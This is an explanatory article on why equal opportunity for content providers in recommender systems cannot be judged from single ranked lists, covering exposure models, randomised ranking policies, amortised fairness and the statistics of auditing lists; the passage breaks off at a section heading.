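# Why equal opportunity for content providers cannot be checked from single recommendation lists

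## What does equal opportunity for content providers mean?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos, songs or job adverts, for one person from a catalogue that may hold millions. Each item has a provider, the person or firm that made it or sells it. Equal opportunity for providers is the principle that items users would want should have the same chance of reaching those users whichever group the providers belong to (for example, men or women, or large or small record labels). Computer scientists first defined this principle for yes-or-no decisions such as loans, and most of the difficulty comes from adapting it to ranked lists.

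### How an item gets its place

When a user opens an app or loads a page, the system receives a request. It then computes a score s(u, i, c), which predicts how useful it would be to recommend item i to user u in context c (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, 2026). The context may include the time of day, the device and the user's recent activity. The system learns to score from logs of past behaviour, mostly clicks, purchases and viewing time. Scoring a whole catalogue with an elaborate model would take too long, so large platforms usually work in two stages. First, a fast model represents users and items as vectors and selects the items closest to the user, called the candidate set. Then a slower, more detailed model scores the candidates, and the system sorts them by score and shows the top few.

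Sorting this way follows the Probability Ranking Principle, a rule from the 1970s according to which a list is most useful to the reader when documents are ordered by their probability of relevance. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, asked whether a rule made for finding books in libraries still suits systems that rank people, products and opinions. Some systems depart from the rule by reordering the list for variety, or by adding a little randomness so that the same request can produce different lists. A system's ranking policy is the rule, random or not, by which it chooses a list for a request.

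Providers range from the hobbyist with a self-produced song to the many contributors to a major film, both examples from *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a book-length survey of the field by Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022). One song may have several providers (the singer, the songwriter, the label), and most studies pick one kind. Who the provider is can also depend on who is searching. On a job site, employers are the providers when applicants browse adverts, and applicants are the providers when recruiters search for candidates.

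A good position brings providers money, through sales, subscriptions, advertising or payment per play, and it also brings them reputation. Singh and Joachims give the examples of job applicants who hope for an interview, Airbnb hosts with a room to let and writers who want readers. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a paper on recommenders that serve several parties at once, describes a typical complaint that an online shop ranks its own goods too high while renting space on its site to other sellers.

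Providers who get too little attention may also quit. De Pasquale and colleagues give a toy example with three creators and 210 users, in groups of 100, 100 and 10. Each user sees one recommendation. Creator 1 appeals to both large groups, Creator 2 mainly to the small one, and Creator 3 to almost nobody. If the system shows everyone their favourite, Creator 1 gets 200 of the 210 recommendations and Creator 2 gets ten. If creators tend to quit when their share falls below a tenth, Creator 2 leaves, and the value of the best item left for the small group drops from 0.9 to 0.2. The example illustrates a mechanism, but because the threshold is an assumption, it can't be used to estimate how often creators quit.

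Equal opportunity for content providers is a matter of provider-side fairness, whereas user-side fairness is about whether different groups of users get equally good recommendations. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) records the shorthand "P-fairness" for producers and "C-fairness" for consumers. As Ekstrand and colleagues observe, a platform can improve one user's list without taking anything from another user, but a place in a list that goes to one provider is unavailable to all others. Users can also ask for recommendations again, while providers mostly have to wait until suitable users turn up.

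### Relevance and exposure

An item is relevant to a user if the user would want it if it appeared, so the same song can be relevant to one listener but not another. Across many users, relevance becomes a probability. In one of Singh and Joachims's examples, an applicant has a relevance of 0.77, meaning that 77 per cent of the employers who make the search would find the applicant relevant.

Exposure is the attention an item can expect from its position. Users don't read a long list evenly, so converting positions into exposure requires a browsing model, which is an assumption about how likely users are to look at each position. Two common models are the logarithmic discount, which gives position j the value 1/log2(1 + j), and the geometric model, in which attention is multiplied by a constant γ at each step down the list. Ekstrand and colleagues write the geometric model as (1 − γ)γ^(j−1),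 where the factor (1 − γ) only makes the values add up to one over an endless list. Leaving that factor out gives the top position a value of 1 in both models. The table uses γ = 0.5.

| Position | Logarithmic discount | Geometric model, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.063 |

The top item gets about 2.6 times the exposure of the fifth under the logarithmic discount, and 16 times under this geometric model. The geometric ratio depends a good deal on γ. With γ = 0.8, the fifth item gets 0.41 of the top item's exposure, close to the logarithmic value. A cruder model gives every item in the top k equal exposure and all others none, so exposure depends only on whether the system recommended the item.

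Small differences in relevance can turn into large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a programming job, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher, but sorting by relevance puts them in the first three places. With the logarithmic discount, the men average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39, which is 45 per cent less. (Singh and Joachims speak of 30 per cent less, which fits the absolute gap of 0.32.)

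### From loans to rankings

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equal opportunity for classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes and no. Take a bank. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay a loan, Ŷ = 1 that the bank grants it, and let A be the applicant's group, 0 or 1. The classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

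In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in either group. Statisticians call this chance the true positive rate. The definition places no condition on people who would default.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as a replacement for demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups regardless of who would repay. They objected that a bank could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. They also objected that parity rules out a perfect classifier when repayment rates differ between groups. Equal opportunity always permits a perfect classifier, which approves everyone who would repay, so the approval rate among those people is 100 per cent in both groups.

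That last advantage doesn't carry over to rankings. A bank with enough money can lend to every good applicant, but a list may have far fewer places than there are items relevant to the user. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that concerns about fairness remain even when the scores are perfectly accurate, and their example of three creators, which contains no prediction errors, shows why. If their preference values are read as the share of each user group that would want a creator's work, the system that shows everyone their favourite reaches 180 of the 182 users who would want Creator 1, about 99 per cent, but only 9 of the 59 who would want Creator 2, about 15 per cent.

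For rankings, the natural translation is that P(recommended | relevant, group) should be equal across provider groups. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, turn this into a count. For a provider group g,

rate(g) = Σ_u (relevant items from g in user u's top k) ÷ Σ_u (all relevant items from g for user u),

where Σ_u means a sum over all users, and items that the user already has drop out. To take account of position, replace each item counted in the numerator with its exposure. The numerator has to stay restricted to relevant items. De Pasquale and colleagues print a version that puts all of a group's exposure on top, and on that version a group could do well through items that nobody wanted.

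Equal opportunity can also be defined in terms of scores. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) requires that relevant items have the same score distribution in every group. But Zhu and colleagues argue, in the case of parity, that an item's place in the list depends on how its score compares with other items' scores for the same user. In their example, two groups have identical score distributions, but one still gets fewer places.

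### A small example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each see two of six videos. Providers in group A made a1, a2 and a3, and providers in group B made b1, b2 and b3. Eight of the nine user-video pairs are relevant for group A, and four of the nine are relevant for group B. An illustration by Zhu and colleagues uses the same counts, 8 and 4. Two systems recommend videos to these users.

| User | Relevant videos | System 1 shows | System 2 shows |
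|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a1, a2, a3, b1 | a1, b1 | a1, a2 |
| Ben | a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 | a2, b2 | b1, a3 |
| Chloe | a1, a2, b3 | a1, b3 | a1, b3 |

If both places in a list count equally, System 1 satisfies demographic parity because each group gets three places out of nine possible pairings. It fails equal opportunity because it shows three of group A's eight relevant pairings (37.5 per cent) and three of group B's four (75 per cent). A relevant video from group B is therefore twice as likely to be shown as one from group A.

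System 2 shows four of A's eight and two of B's four, so both rates are 50 per cent and equal opportunity holds. Parity fails because A gets four places and B gets two. The order within the lists does not change the result for equal opportunity, as both rates are 0.41 with the logarithmic discount.

The two criteria also give different results on real data. Zhu and colleagues ran a widely used algorithm, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, on Amazon purchases by about 4,000 users, treating product categories as the groups and purchases kept out of the training data as the relevant items. Grocery products took a top-five place in 0.28 per cent of their possible pairings with users and pet products in 0.19 per cent of theirs, so by demographic parity the algorithm favoured groceries. Among relevant pairings, the rates were 3.9 per cent for groceries and 4.8 per cent for pet products, so by equal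 opportunity it favoured pet products.

Whether parity or equal opportunity is the right criterion depends on how far one trusts the record of relevance. Zhu and colleagues would use parity where a system ranks job candidates of different genders or races, and equal opportunity for films and songs. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, equal opportunity assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, while parity fits the view that the groups are alike in what matters and that any measured difference comes from discrimination or faulty data. Equal opportunity would therefore not correct for bias in the record. Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that bias among 3 per cent of employers might explain the men's tiny advantage in their example.

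Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar individuals, whatever their group. In a ranking, this means similar exposure for items of similar relevance. System 2 fails this standard even though it gives the groups equal opportunity. Ben would want b2 just as much as b1, but b2 appears in nobody's list, so its provider doesn't benefit from how well group B did as a whole.

### Why "this list is fair" is not yet a claim

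Chloe's list contains a1 and b3 in both systems, so it can't show which system produced it, even though only one of them satisfies equal opportunity. Ana's list from System 2 is misleading. System 2 satisfies equal opportunity, but this list has two videos from group A and none from group B, although Ana would have liked b1. Anyone who saw only this list would suspect a bias against group B.

Both sums in the formula run over all users, so a single list adds at most k items to the numerator, while the denominator also includes every relevant item that did not appear. Dong, Jin and colleagues apply this form of the criterion to TikTok in *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (2024). They define relevance, recommendation and group as random variables on the set of all user-item pairs, so the resulting probabilities describe the whole set. Hardt and colleagues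 had already noted that their criterion depends only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. They assumed that distribution was known, because one can estimate it very accurately from samples when the groups are reasonably balanced. A list of ten songs is too small a sample for that. Rampisela (2025) makes the same point about fairness generally in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*: one cannot label a single data instance fair or unfair without considering others or bringing in further information.

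Calling a single list fair, in the sense of equal opportunity, is incomplete in the same way as calling a single coin toss fair. A complete claim would specify the ranking policy, the requests it covers, the provider groups, the test of relevance and the browsing model. If the policy is random, the claim would also have to be based on each item's expected exposure, which is its average exposure over the lists the policy could have produced for the same request.

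Some claims about single lists make sense, such as "Four of these ten candidates are women", and Ekstrand and colleagues accept that in recruitment each list may have to be fair by itself. But such a count measures representation, not whether relevant candidates had equal chances. One can also compute the two rates for a single user whose tastes are fully known. For Ana under System 2, they are two out of three for group A and zero out of one for group B, but these are not the system's rates. For a user with no relevant item from group B, that group's rate would be zero divided by zero.

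A single list cannot show whether a system gives content providers equal opportunity, for four reasons. First, only one item can hold each position, so two equally relevant items cannot both come first. Second, a list contains so few relevant items from each group that rates computed from it would vary widely by chance. Third, relevant items that the system never showed leave no record of clicks or purchases, so the total number of relevant items, which is the denominator of the rate, is unknown. Fourth, rates that are equal across groups for each user can be unequal when all users are pooled, and vice versa, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

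## Why can one list not share exposure equally?

Suppose two songs are equally relevant to a listener, but only one can come first. Under the geometric browsing model with γ = 0.5, the first song gets an exposure of 1 and the second gets 0.5, although nothing about the songs justifies the difference. If every listener who makes the same request gets the same list, one singer will get twice the other's exposure until the list changes.

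If the system instead tosses a coin for the order, each song comes first half the time, so its expected exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each list still gives 1 to one song and 0.5 to the other. The exposure is equal only when averaged over the lists that the ranking policy could have produced.

### The principle of equal expected exposure

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into the general principle that, for a given request, items of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure. This principle applies the old rule "treat like cases alike" to rankings. Ekstrand and colleagues trace that rule through Aristotle to Plato.

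To state the principle exactly, write π(σ | q) for the probability that the ranking policy answers request q with the ordering σ. These probabilities add up to one over all possible orderings. The expected exposure of item d is then

ε(d) = Σ_σ π(σ | q) × γ^(position of d in σ − 1).

A system that always returns the same list gives one ordering probability 1. Diaz and colleagues call such a policy deterministic and argue that it always violates the principle. The best possible list for a request puts the relevant items at the top in some order and the irrelevant ones below. Exposure falls with each position, so the relevant items get unequal exposure among themselves, and so do the irrelevant ones. Better predictions of relevance don't help, because exposure is unequal even when the predictions are perfect.

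But there are m!(n − m)! lists that are equally good for the user. With five items, two of them relevant, there are twelve. A policy that picks one of these lists at random puts each relevant item in each of the top m positions equally often, so every relevant item can expect

(1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1)) ÷ m = (1 − γ^m) ÷ (m(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 for two relevant items, 0.58 for three and 0.20 for ten. If relevance is binary, the user loses nothing, because every list the policy can produce has all the relevant items at the top.

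The word "always" needs two qualifications. The first is that exposure has to fall with position. A cruder model gives equal exposure to the top k places and none to the rest. Under that model, a single list can treat all relevant items equally if they all fit in the top k places. Otherwise, some of them get no exposure.

The principle also applies only when some items are equally relevant. In the job-seeker example from Singh and Joachims, no two of the six applicants are, so the principle, taken literally, permits the list sorted by relevance, with all three men above all three women. To object to that list, one has to treat applicants whose relevance differs by a hundredth as equals, require exposure to be proportional to relevance, or compare the groups directly.

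### Can one list at least be fair to groups?

A single list can sometimes share exposure equally between groups. Suppose there are four equally relevant videos, two from group A and two from group B, and a browsing model assigns the four positions exposures of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The order A, B, B, A gives group A 4 + 1 = 5 and group B 3 + 2 = 5, even though one of A's videos has four times the exposure of the other. The indivisibility argument therefore rules out equal exposure for individual items but not always for groups, because an advantage at one position can offset a disadvantage at another.

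Whether lower positions can make up for the first depends on the browsing model. With γ = 0.5, the first position gets an exposure of 1 and the next three together get 0.875. The group in the first position therefore gets more exposure, however the other positions are assigned. A longer list wouldn't change this, because the sum 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on stays below 1 for a list of any length.

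The logarithmic discount lies between these two cases. For six applicants in two groups of three, no fixed order gives both groups the same average exposure. The closest order gives one group positions 1, 5 and 6 and the other positions 2, 3 and 4, for averages of 0.58 and 0.52. The gap is about 10 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the list sorted by relevance. A fixed list can therefore be much fairer to groups than one sorted by relevance, and the fact that positions cannot be divided does not excuse a 45 per cent gap.

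Sharing exposure equally in one list is also difficult when groups have different numbers of relevant items. In the example of the six videos, Ana would want three from group A and one from group B, and her list has two places. If both places count equally, group B's rate in any one list is either 0 or 100 per cent, while group A's can be 0, 33 or 67 per cent. The rates match only when the list contains nothing that Ana wants, so no useful single list can provide equal opportunity. A policy that draws two of her four relevant videos at random can, because each video has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen and both groups therefore have a rate of 50 per cent.

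### Randomising the order for one request

Choosing among equally good lists is simple when each item is either relevant or not. With graded relevance, the system has to decide how often a slightly less relevant item should come first. The number of possible orderings also soon becomes unmanageable, since even ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

Instead of listing every possible ranking, Singh and Joachims use a matrix in which the entry P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears at position j. Every row adds up to one because each item must have a position, and every column adds up to one because each position must hold an item. An item's expected exposure is the sum over positions of P(i, j) times the exposure at position j. The ranking's usefulness to the user is also a sum of matrix entries multiplied by known numbers. Finding the most useful matrix that meets a fairness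 condition is therefore a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For ten items, the program has 100 unknowns.

A matrix of probabilities is not something that a system can show to anybody, so the next step is to split it into actual lists. Take three items, with a and b equally relevant and c less so, and suppose that the system has settled on these probabilities:

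| Item | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

One first picks any order whose three matrix entries are all above zero, such as a, b, c, with entries 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The smallest entry is 0.4, so this list gets a probability of 0.4, and one subtracts 0.4 from each of the three entries. The order b, a, c then gets a probability of 0.4 in the same way. The remainder splits into a, c, b and b, c, a, each with probability 0.1, which leaves every entry at zero. For each request, the system draws one of the four lists with these probabilities. With γ = 0.5, the expected exposure is 0.725 each for a and b, and 0.3 for c.

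A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that the procedure works for every matrix of this kind. The procedure needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 lists, which is 82 for ten items. Some matrices can be split in more than one way, as Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) point out in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*. If three items are equally likely to appear in any position, the lists abc, bca and cab work, and so do acb, bac and cba. Heuss and colleagues use this freedom to avoid lists in which one item stands out visually and draws more attention than its position would suggest. They also extend the method to lists that show only the top few items.

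For the six job applicants, Singh and Joachims computed the most useful policy that gives men and women equal average exposure. One policy that achieves their result alternates men and women down the list, with a man first half the time and a woman first the other half. Both groups then have an average exposure of 0.55, and the ranking's usefulness to employers falls by only 0.4 per cent. Exposure is still unequal within each group. The first man can expect an exposure of 0.82 and the third 0.37, although their relevances differ by only 0.02.

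The loss of usefulness is small only because the applicants are so similar. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, a rule of equal average exposure would still require the same alternation, and employers would lose about a fifth of the ranking's usefulness. The earlier objection to demographic parity therefore also applies to random rankings. Making exposure proportional to relevance avoids most of that loss, since the women would then be due very little exposure.

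Plackett–Luce sampling is a simpler way to randomise and requires no optimisation. The system draws the first item with a probability proportional to its score raised to a power α, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining items until the list is complete. At α = 0 all orders are equally likely, and as α grows the policy approaches ordinary sorting. For two items with scores of 0.80 and 0.75, the higher-scoring one comes first 52 per cent of the time at α = 1, 66 per cent at α = 10 and 99.8 per cent at α = 100.

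Diaz and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce sampling with a method that ignores scores and swaps random pairs of positions. They used both methods to reshuffle the top 100 items in film recommendations and in search results from a public evaluation of search engines. At every level of inequality in exposure, Plackett–Luce sampling kept more of the exposure on relevant items. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) applies the same kind of sampling to choose which documents a language model is given to use in its answers, and it also has a setting for how random the ranking is.

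Careless randomising, however, can greatly reduce the quality of recommendations. *When Diffusion Recommenders Stop Sampling* (2026) reports a test with SASRec, a widely used recommender that predicts a user's next item from the previous ones. Adding random noise to the score of every item in the catalogue and then sorting, which amounts to Plackett–Luce sampling, cut a standard measure of the quality of the top five places by about 80 per cent. The loss in the applicants' case is 0.4 per cent because near-equals change places. Noise across a whole catalogue also moves up items that the user almost certainly doesn't want, which doesn't improve equal opportunity.

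Users may also find it odd when a random policy returns different lists for the same request. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that the same person always gets the same list for the same request. Exposure is then equal across users but not for any one of them. Somebody who tested such a system by repeating a request a hundred times would see the same list every time and wrongly conclude that the policy was deterministic.

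### AI search as a ranking policy

Chatbots and AI search engines already give different answers to the same question. When someone asks which phone to buy, the answer typically names a few products, so it is in effect a short recommendation list, and the manufacturers are the providers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to the public ChatGPT and Gemini websites and to Google Search, which sometimes puts an AI-written overview above its results. The repeats were usually about two hours apart. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of products named in both by the number named in at least one.

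The average overlap was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for Google's overviews. If each answer named five products, two ChatGPT answers to the same question would share one or two, and two overviews would share three. The real overlap is somewhat higher, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, each answer is only one draw from the policy, and a manufacturer missing from one answer may well appear in the next.

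Exposure can remain unequal even when recommendation lists vary. Consider a policy that puts brand X before an equally relevant brand Y nine times out of ten. With γ = 0.5, brand X's expected exposure is 0.95 and brand Y's is 0.55. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, found both variation and inequality in four AI search engines. When they repeated Swiss shopping questions within 24 hours, the average overlap in brands was 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the kind of product. Yet over about six weeks, a few websites received most of the citations. The average Gini coefficient was 0.715, on a scale where 0 means all sites receive equally many citations and a value close to 1 means one site receives nearly all of them.

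Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *The Popular Get More Popular*. They asked three AI search engines 80 Italian shopping questions, ten times in each of eight settings, with and without web search and with different descriptions of the buyer. They then counted how often each brand appeared in the 19,200 answers, which estimates its expected exposure if every mention is assumed to count equally. With web search on, the engines named or cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector. The study measured popularity by the number of Google searches for the brand's name.

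That is clear evidence against demographic parity between popular and obscure brands. It is much weaker evidence about equal opportunity, because Monaco and colleagues did not measure relevance in this part of the study, and well-known brands may suit more buyers. Their second experiment comes closer to testing it. They gave four language models five product pages to rank, and on one page they changed only the names of the brand and the product. They varied the order of the pages and repeated every ranking. The page's average rank was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with invented ones.

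Neither indivisible positions nor bad luck in a single answer can explain the gap, because the text was otherwise identical and the figures are averages over many runs. The gap violates equal expected exposure if the two versions of the page are equally relevant. That premise is open to dispute, since a buyer may reasonably trust a known brand more than an unknown one. But the effect doesn't look like a general preference for fame, because when two other real brands signed the page in turn, the more popular one had no significant advantage. The disadvantage fell on the unknown name, and a new provider is in the same position.

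### Balancing exposure over a series of requests

The other repair is for the system to record how much exposure each provider has had and make up any shortfall later, rather than make each request fair in expectation. With two equally relevant songs, it would alternate which one comes first. Both would average exactly 0.75 after every second request, whereas with a coin toss they would average 0.75 only in the long run.

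Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, developed this idea, known as amortised fairness. They start from a demanding standard for individuals, equity of attention, under which each person or item in a ranking should receive attention in proportion to its relevance. A single ranking will hardly ever meet it, because relevance depends on the items and the request while attention depends mostly on position. So they apply the standard to totals. Over a series of rankings, the ratio

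(total attention received) ÷ (total relevance)

should be the same for everyone. To measure unfairness, they scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to one in every ranking, take the difference between the two totals for each individual, and add up the differences regardless of sign.

Their system reorders each new list to make this sum as small as possible while keeping a minimum share of the original list's measured quality. If the minimum is 0.8, the new list must keep at least 80 per cent of that quality. At 1 the system can only reorder tied items, and at 0 it can use any order.

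Biega and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 100 equally relevant individuals and all attention going to the top place. When the order never changed, unfairness grew by 1.98 with every request. When the system rotated the top place, unfairness returned to zero after every hundredth request, because each individual had then been first equally often, and quality did not drop. The results were worse when relevance varied. When relevance scores fell linearly, the system beat plain sorting only if the quality floor was below 0.8. When they fell exponentially, any floor of 0.5 or more prevented the system from reordering the list.

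They also built rankings from Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' review ratings as relevance. Most Airbnb ratings are high and close together, so the listings resembled the 100 equally relevant items, and without a strict quality floor, unfairness again fell close to zero at regular intervals. When only the top place counted, a full cycle took as many requests as there were listings (1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong). Balancing took even longer on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, because each author appeared in few rankings and the system had few chances to make up a shortfall. No actual guests or readers took part in these experiments, and the attention figures come from browsing models.

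In a footnote, Diaz and colleagues object that a system that balances total exposure might make up a provider's shortfall on unsuitable requests. Suppose that two jazz singers are equally relevant to 100 requests for jazz, and that the system puts the same one first and the other second every time. With γ = 0.5, the first singer gets an exposure of 100 and the second gets 50. The system could make up the missing 50 by putting the second singer in second place on 100 requests for heavy metal. The totals would match, but jazz listeners would still be twice as likely to notice the first singer, and metal fans would have received 100 unwanted recommendations. Equal opportunity counts only the exposure of relevant items, so the second singer's exposure would still be 50.

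The quality floor in *Equity of Attention* limits such compensation but doesn't rule it out, since any floor below 1 leaves some room for less relevant items. A stricter method could count attention only on requests for which the provider is relevant. Diaz and colleagues instead measure exposure separately for each request, and later base an error score on the difference between the exposure items get and the exposure they should get. In their experiments, they could draw 50 lists from the policy for the same request. An outsider can rarely do that with a personalised recommender, because the request includes the user's history and the time of day and may never recur in the same form.

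## How much evidence does one list contain?

A single list is a small sample of what a system does, and a short calculation shows how much such a sample can reveal. Suppose that providers in one group make 30 per cent of the relevant items. Under equal opportunity, the group should then also make 30 per cent of the relevant items that users see. Take a list of ten relevant items, count every position equally, and assume for now that the system fills each slot independently of the others. The chance that exactly x of the ten come from the group is then

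P(x) = C(10, x) × 0.3^x × 0.7^(10 − x),

where C(10, x) is the number of ways to pick x slots out of ten. The table compares this fair system with one in which the group gets 24 per cent of the slots, four-fifths of its due.

| Items from the group in a list of ten | Fair system (30%) | Unfair system (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 24.3% |
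| 4 or more | 35.0% | 20.1% |

Even the fair system leaves the group out of 2.8 per cent of its lists and gives it at most one slot in about 15 per cent of them. On a platform that produces a million lists a day, about 28,000 will not include the group, so anyone who collects screenshots will find a few.

An auditor who flagged only lists with no items from the group would catch the unfair system 6.4 per cent of the time. Also flagging lists with one item raises this to 27 per cent, but the auditor would then wrongly flag 15 per cent of the fair system's lists. If the two systems seemed equally likely beforehand, a list with no items from the group raises the probability that the system is unfair from 50 to 69 per cent. A list with three items from the group lowers it only to 48 per cent.

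### How many slots would be enough?

Statisticians often plan a test so that it has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. In n independent slots, the group's observed share varies around its true share p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, the auditor should object only if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 30 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, this cut-off has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above 24 per cent. The two distances together must equal the gap of six percentage points:

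1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ n) + 0.84 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ n) = 0.06.

Solving for n gives about 440 slots, or 44 lists of ten. Only slots with relevant items count, so if half of what the system shows is irrelevant, the auditor needs 88 lists.

A share of 24 per cent is also more unfair than "four-fifths" suggests. The other providers then get 76 per cent of the slots instead of 70, so a relevant item from the group is only 74 per cent as likely to be recommended as a relevant item from another provider. If it were exactly four-fifths as likely, the group's share would be 25.5 per cent, and detecting that shortfall would take about 800 slots.

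Slots in real lists aren't independent. A jazz fan gets a list full of jazz, and if most jazz providers belong to one group, the list leans towards that group. If every pair of slots in a list of m has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's share and the number of slots needed both grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten slots and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so about 840 slots are needed instead of 440.

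Book recommendations show how large the correlation can be. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) reports an experiment in which several algorithms each recommended 50 books to each of 1,000 users. For algorithms that learned from which books people had rated or shelved, ignoring the scores, the share of women among authors of known gender varied between users' lists with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.32. If the 50 books were independent draws, it would be about 0.07. If every author's gender had been known, the observed spread would imply a correlation of 0.10 to 0.39 between two books in the same list. The true range is probably a little lower, because the share varies more by chance when a list has fewer books whose author's gender is known. At a correlation of 0.39, an auditor would need about 200 lists of ten.

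Collecting many lists from one user doesn't solve the problem. If any two recommendations to the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then n of them provide as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones, which is always less than ten. A thousand provide as much evidence as 9.9 independent ones. They mostly reflect that person's tastes, because they follow what the person has read. On data from GoodReads, a site where readers rate books, one algorithm gave books by women an average of 42 per cent of the places, with a standard deviation of 26 points across readers. A reader one standard deviation below the average would see 16 per cent, however many lists that reader saved.

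Systems that barely personalise are an exception. One algorithm in the same experiment produced 50,000 recommendations from only 69 different books, and women's share hardly varied from user to user (a standard deviation of 0.01). Any one of those lists was a good guide to how often women appeared overall, but not to equal opportunity, because the users wanted different books.

### Tests for single lists

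Computer scientists have nevertheless designed fairness measures for single rankings. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compare a group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of everybody in the ranking. Their simplest measure is

rND = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ |share of the top i − share overall| ÷ log2(i), for i = 10, 20, 30, …,

where Z scales the result so that 0 is the best possible value and 1 the worst. Dividing by the logarithm gives more weight to gaps near the top. Suppose that ten of 20 candidates are women and three of them are in the top ten. The difference at the first cut-off is 0.2, the worst possible difference is 0.5, and at the second cut-off everyone is included, so rND is 0.4. Two variants replace the simple difference with a ratio or with a measure of distance between distributions.

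As Yang and Stoyanovich state, these measures quantify demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. The measures also do not account for chance. In the 30 per cent example, a fair list of ten differs from that figure by 11 percentage points on average, nearly twice the six-point gap that the auditor wants to find.

The ranked group fairness test in *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) allows for chance. It starts from a minimum proportion p for a protected group and a tolerated risk α of rejecting a fair list, which the paper sets at 10 per cent. For each position i, the test counts the group's members in the first i places and calculates the probability that i independent draws, each with probability p of selecting a member, would produce that many or fewer. The list fails if this probability is α or less at any position. The table shows the case of p = 0.3.

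| Places counted | Chance of no member of the group | Chance of at most one | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.8% | 42.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 32.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 1 |
| 11 | 2.0% | 11.3% | 1 |
| 12 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 2 |

For a list of ten, the test therefore only requires that somebody from the group appear in the first seven places. The fair system from the start of this section fails the test on 8.2 per cent of its lists and the unfair one on 14.6 per cent, so more than five in six of the unfair system's lists pass.

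In longer lists, checking every position gives a fair list many chances to fail. By position 12, the test has rejected 12.4 per cent of fair lists instead of the intended 10. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by requiring stronger evidence to reject a list at each check. For a list of 100 with p = 0.3, they lower α from 0.1 to 0.022. *FairSearch* (2019), a paper on a software tool for fair search results, gives the same reason for the correction. But for a list of 40, which is longer than most recommendation lists, no value of α gives the intended risk when p is 0.4 or less.

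Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with XING, a career site used mainly in German-speaking countries. The first ten results for "economist" were a woman followed by nine men, and the first ten for "copywriter" had one woman, in seventh place. Without correction, both lists fail at p = 0.4 and pass at p = 0.3. The choice of p therefore matters, and it has to come from a law or a voluntary commitment, such as Spain's rule that at least 40 per cent of candidates in larger voting districts must be women. Zehlike and colleagues also picked these searches from 54 because their top ten differed clearly from their top 40. Among 54 fair lists of ten, four or five would fail at p = 0.3 by chance, and a lawsuit based on selected lists would face that objection too.

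Neither method tests equal opportunity, because both count every member of the group in the list, relevant or not. One could test it by setting p to the group's share of the relevant items and counting only relevant items in the list, but with ten slots this test would be as weak as the calculations above suggest.

### When each list is a decision

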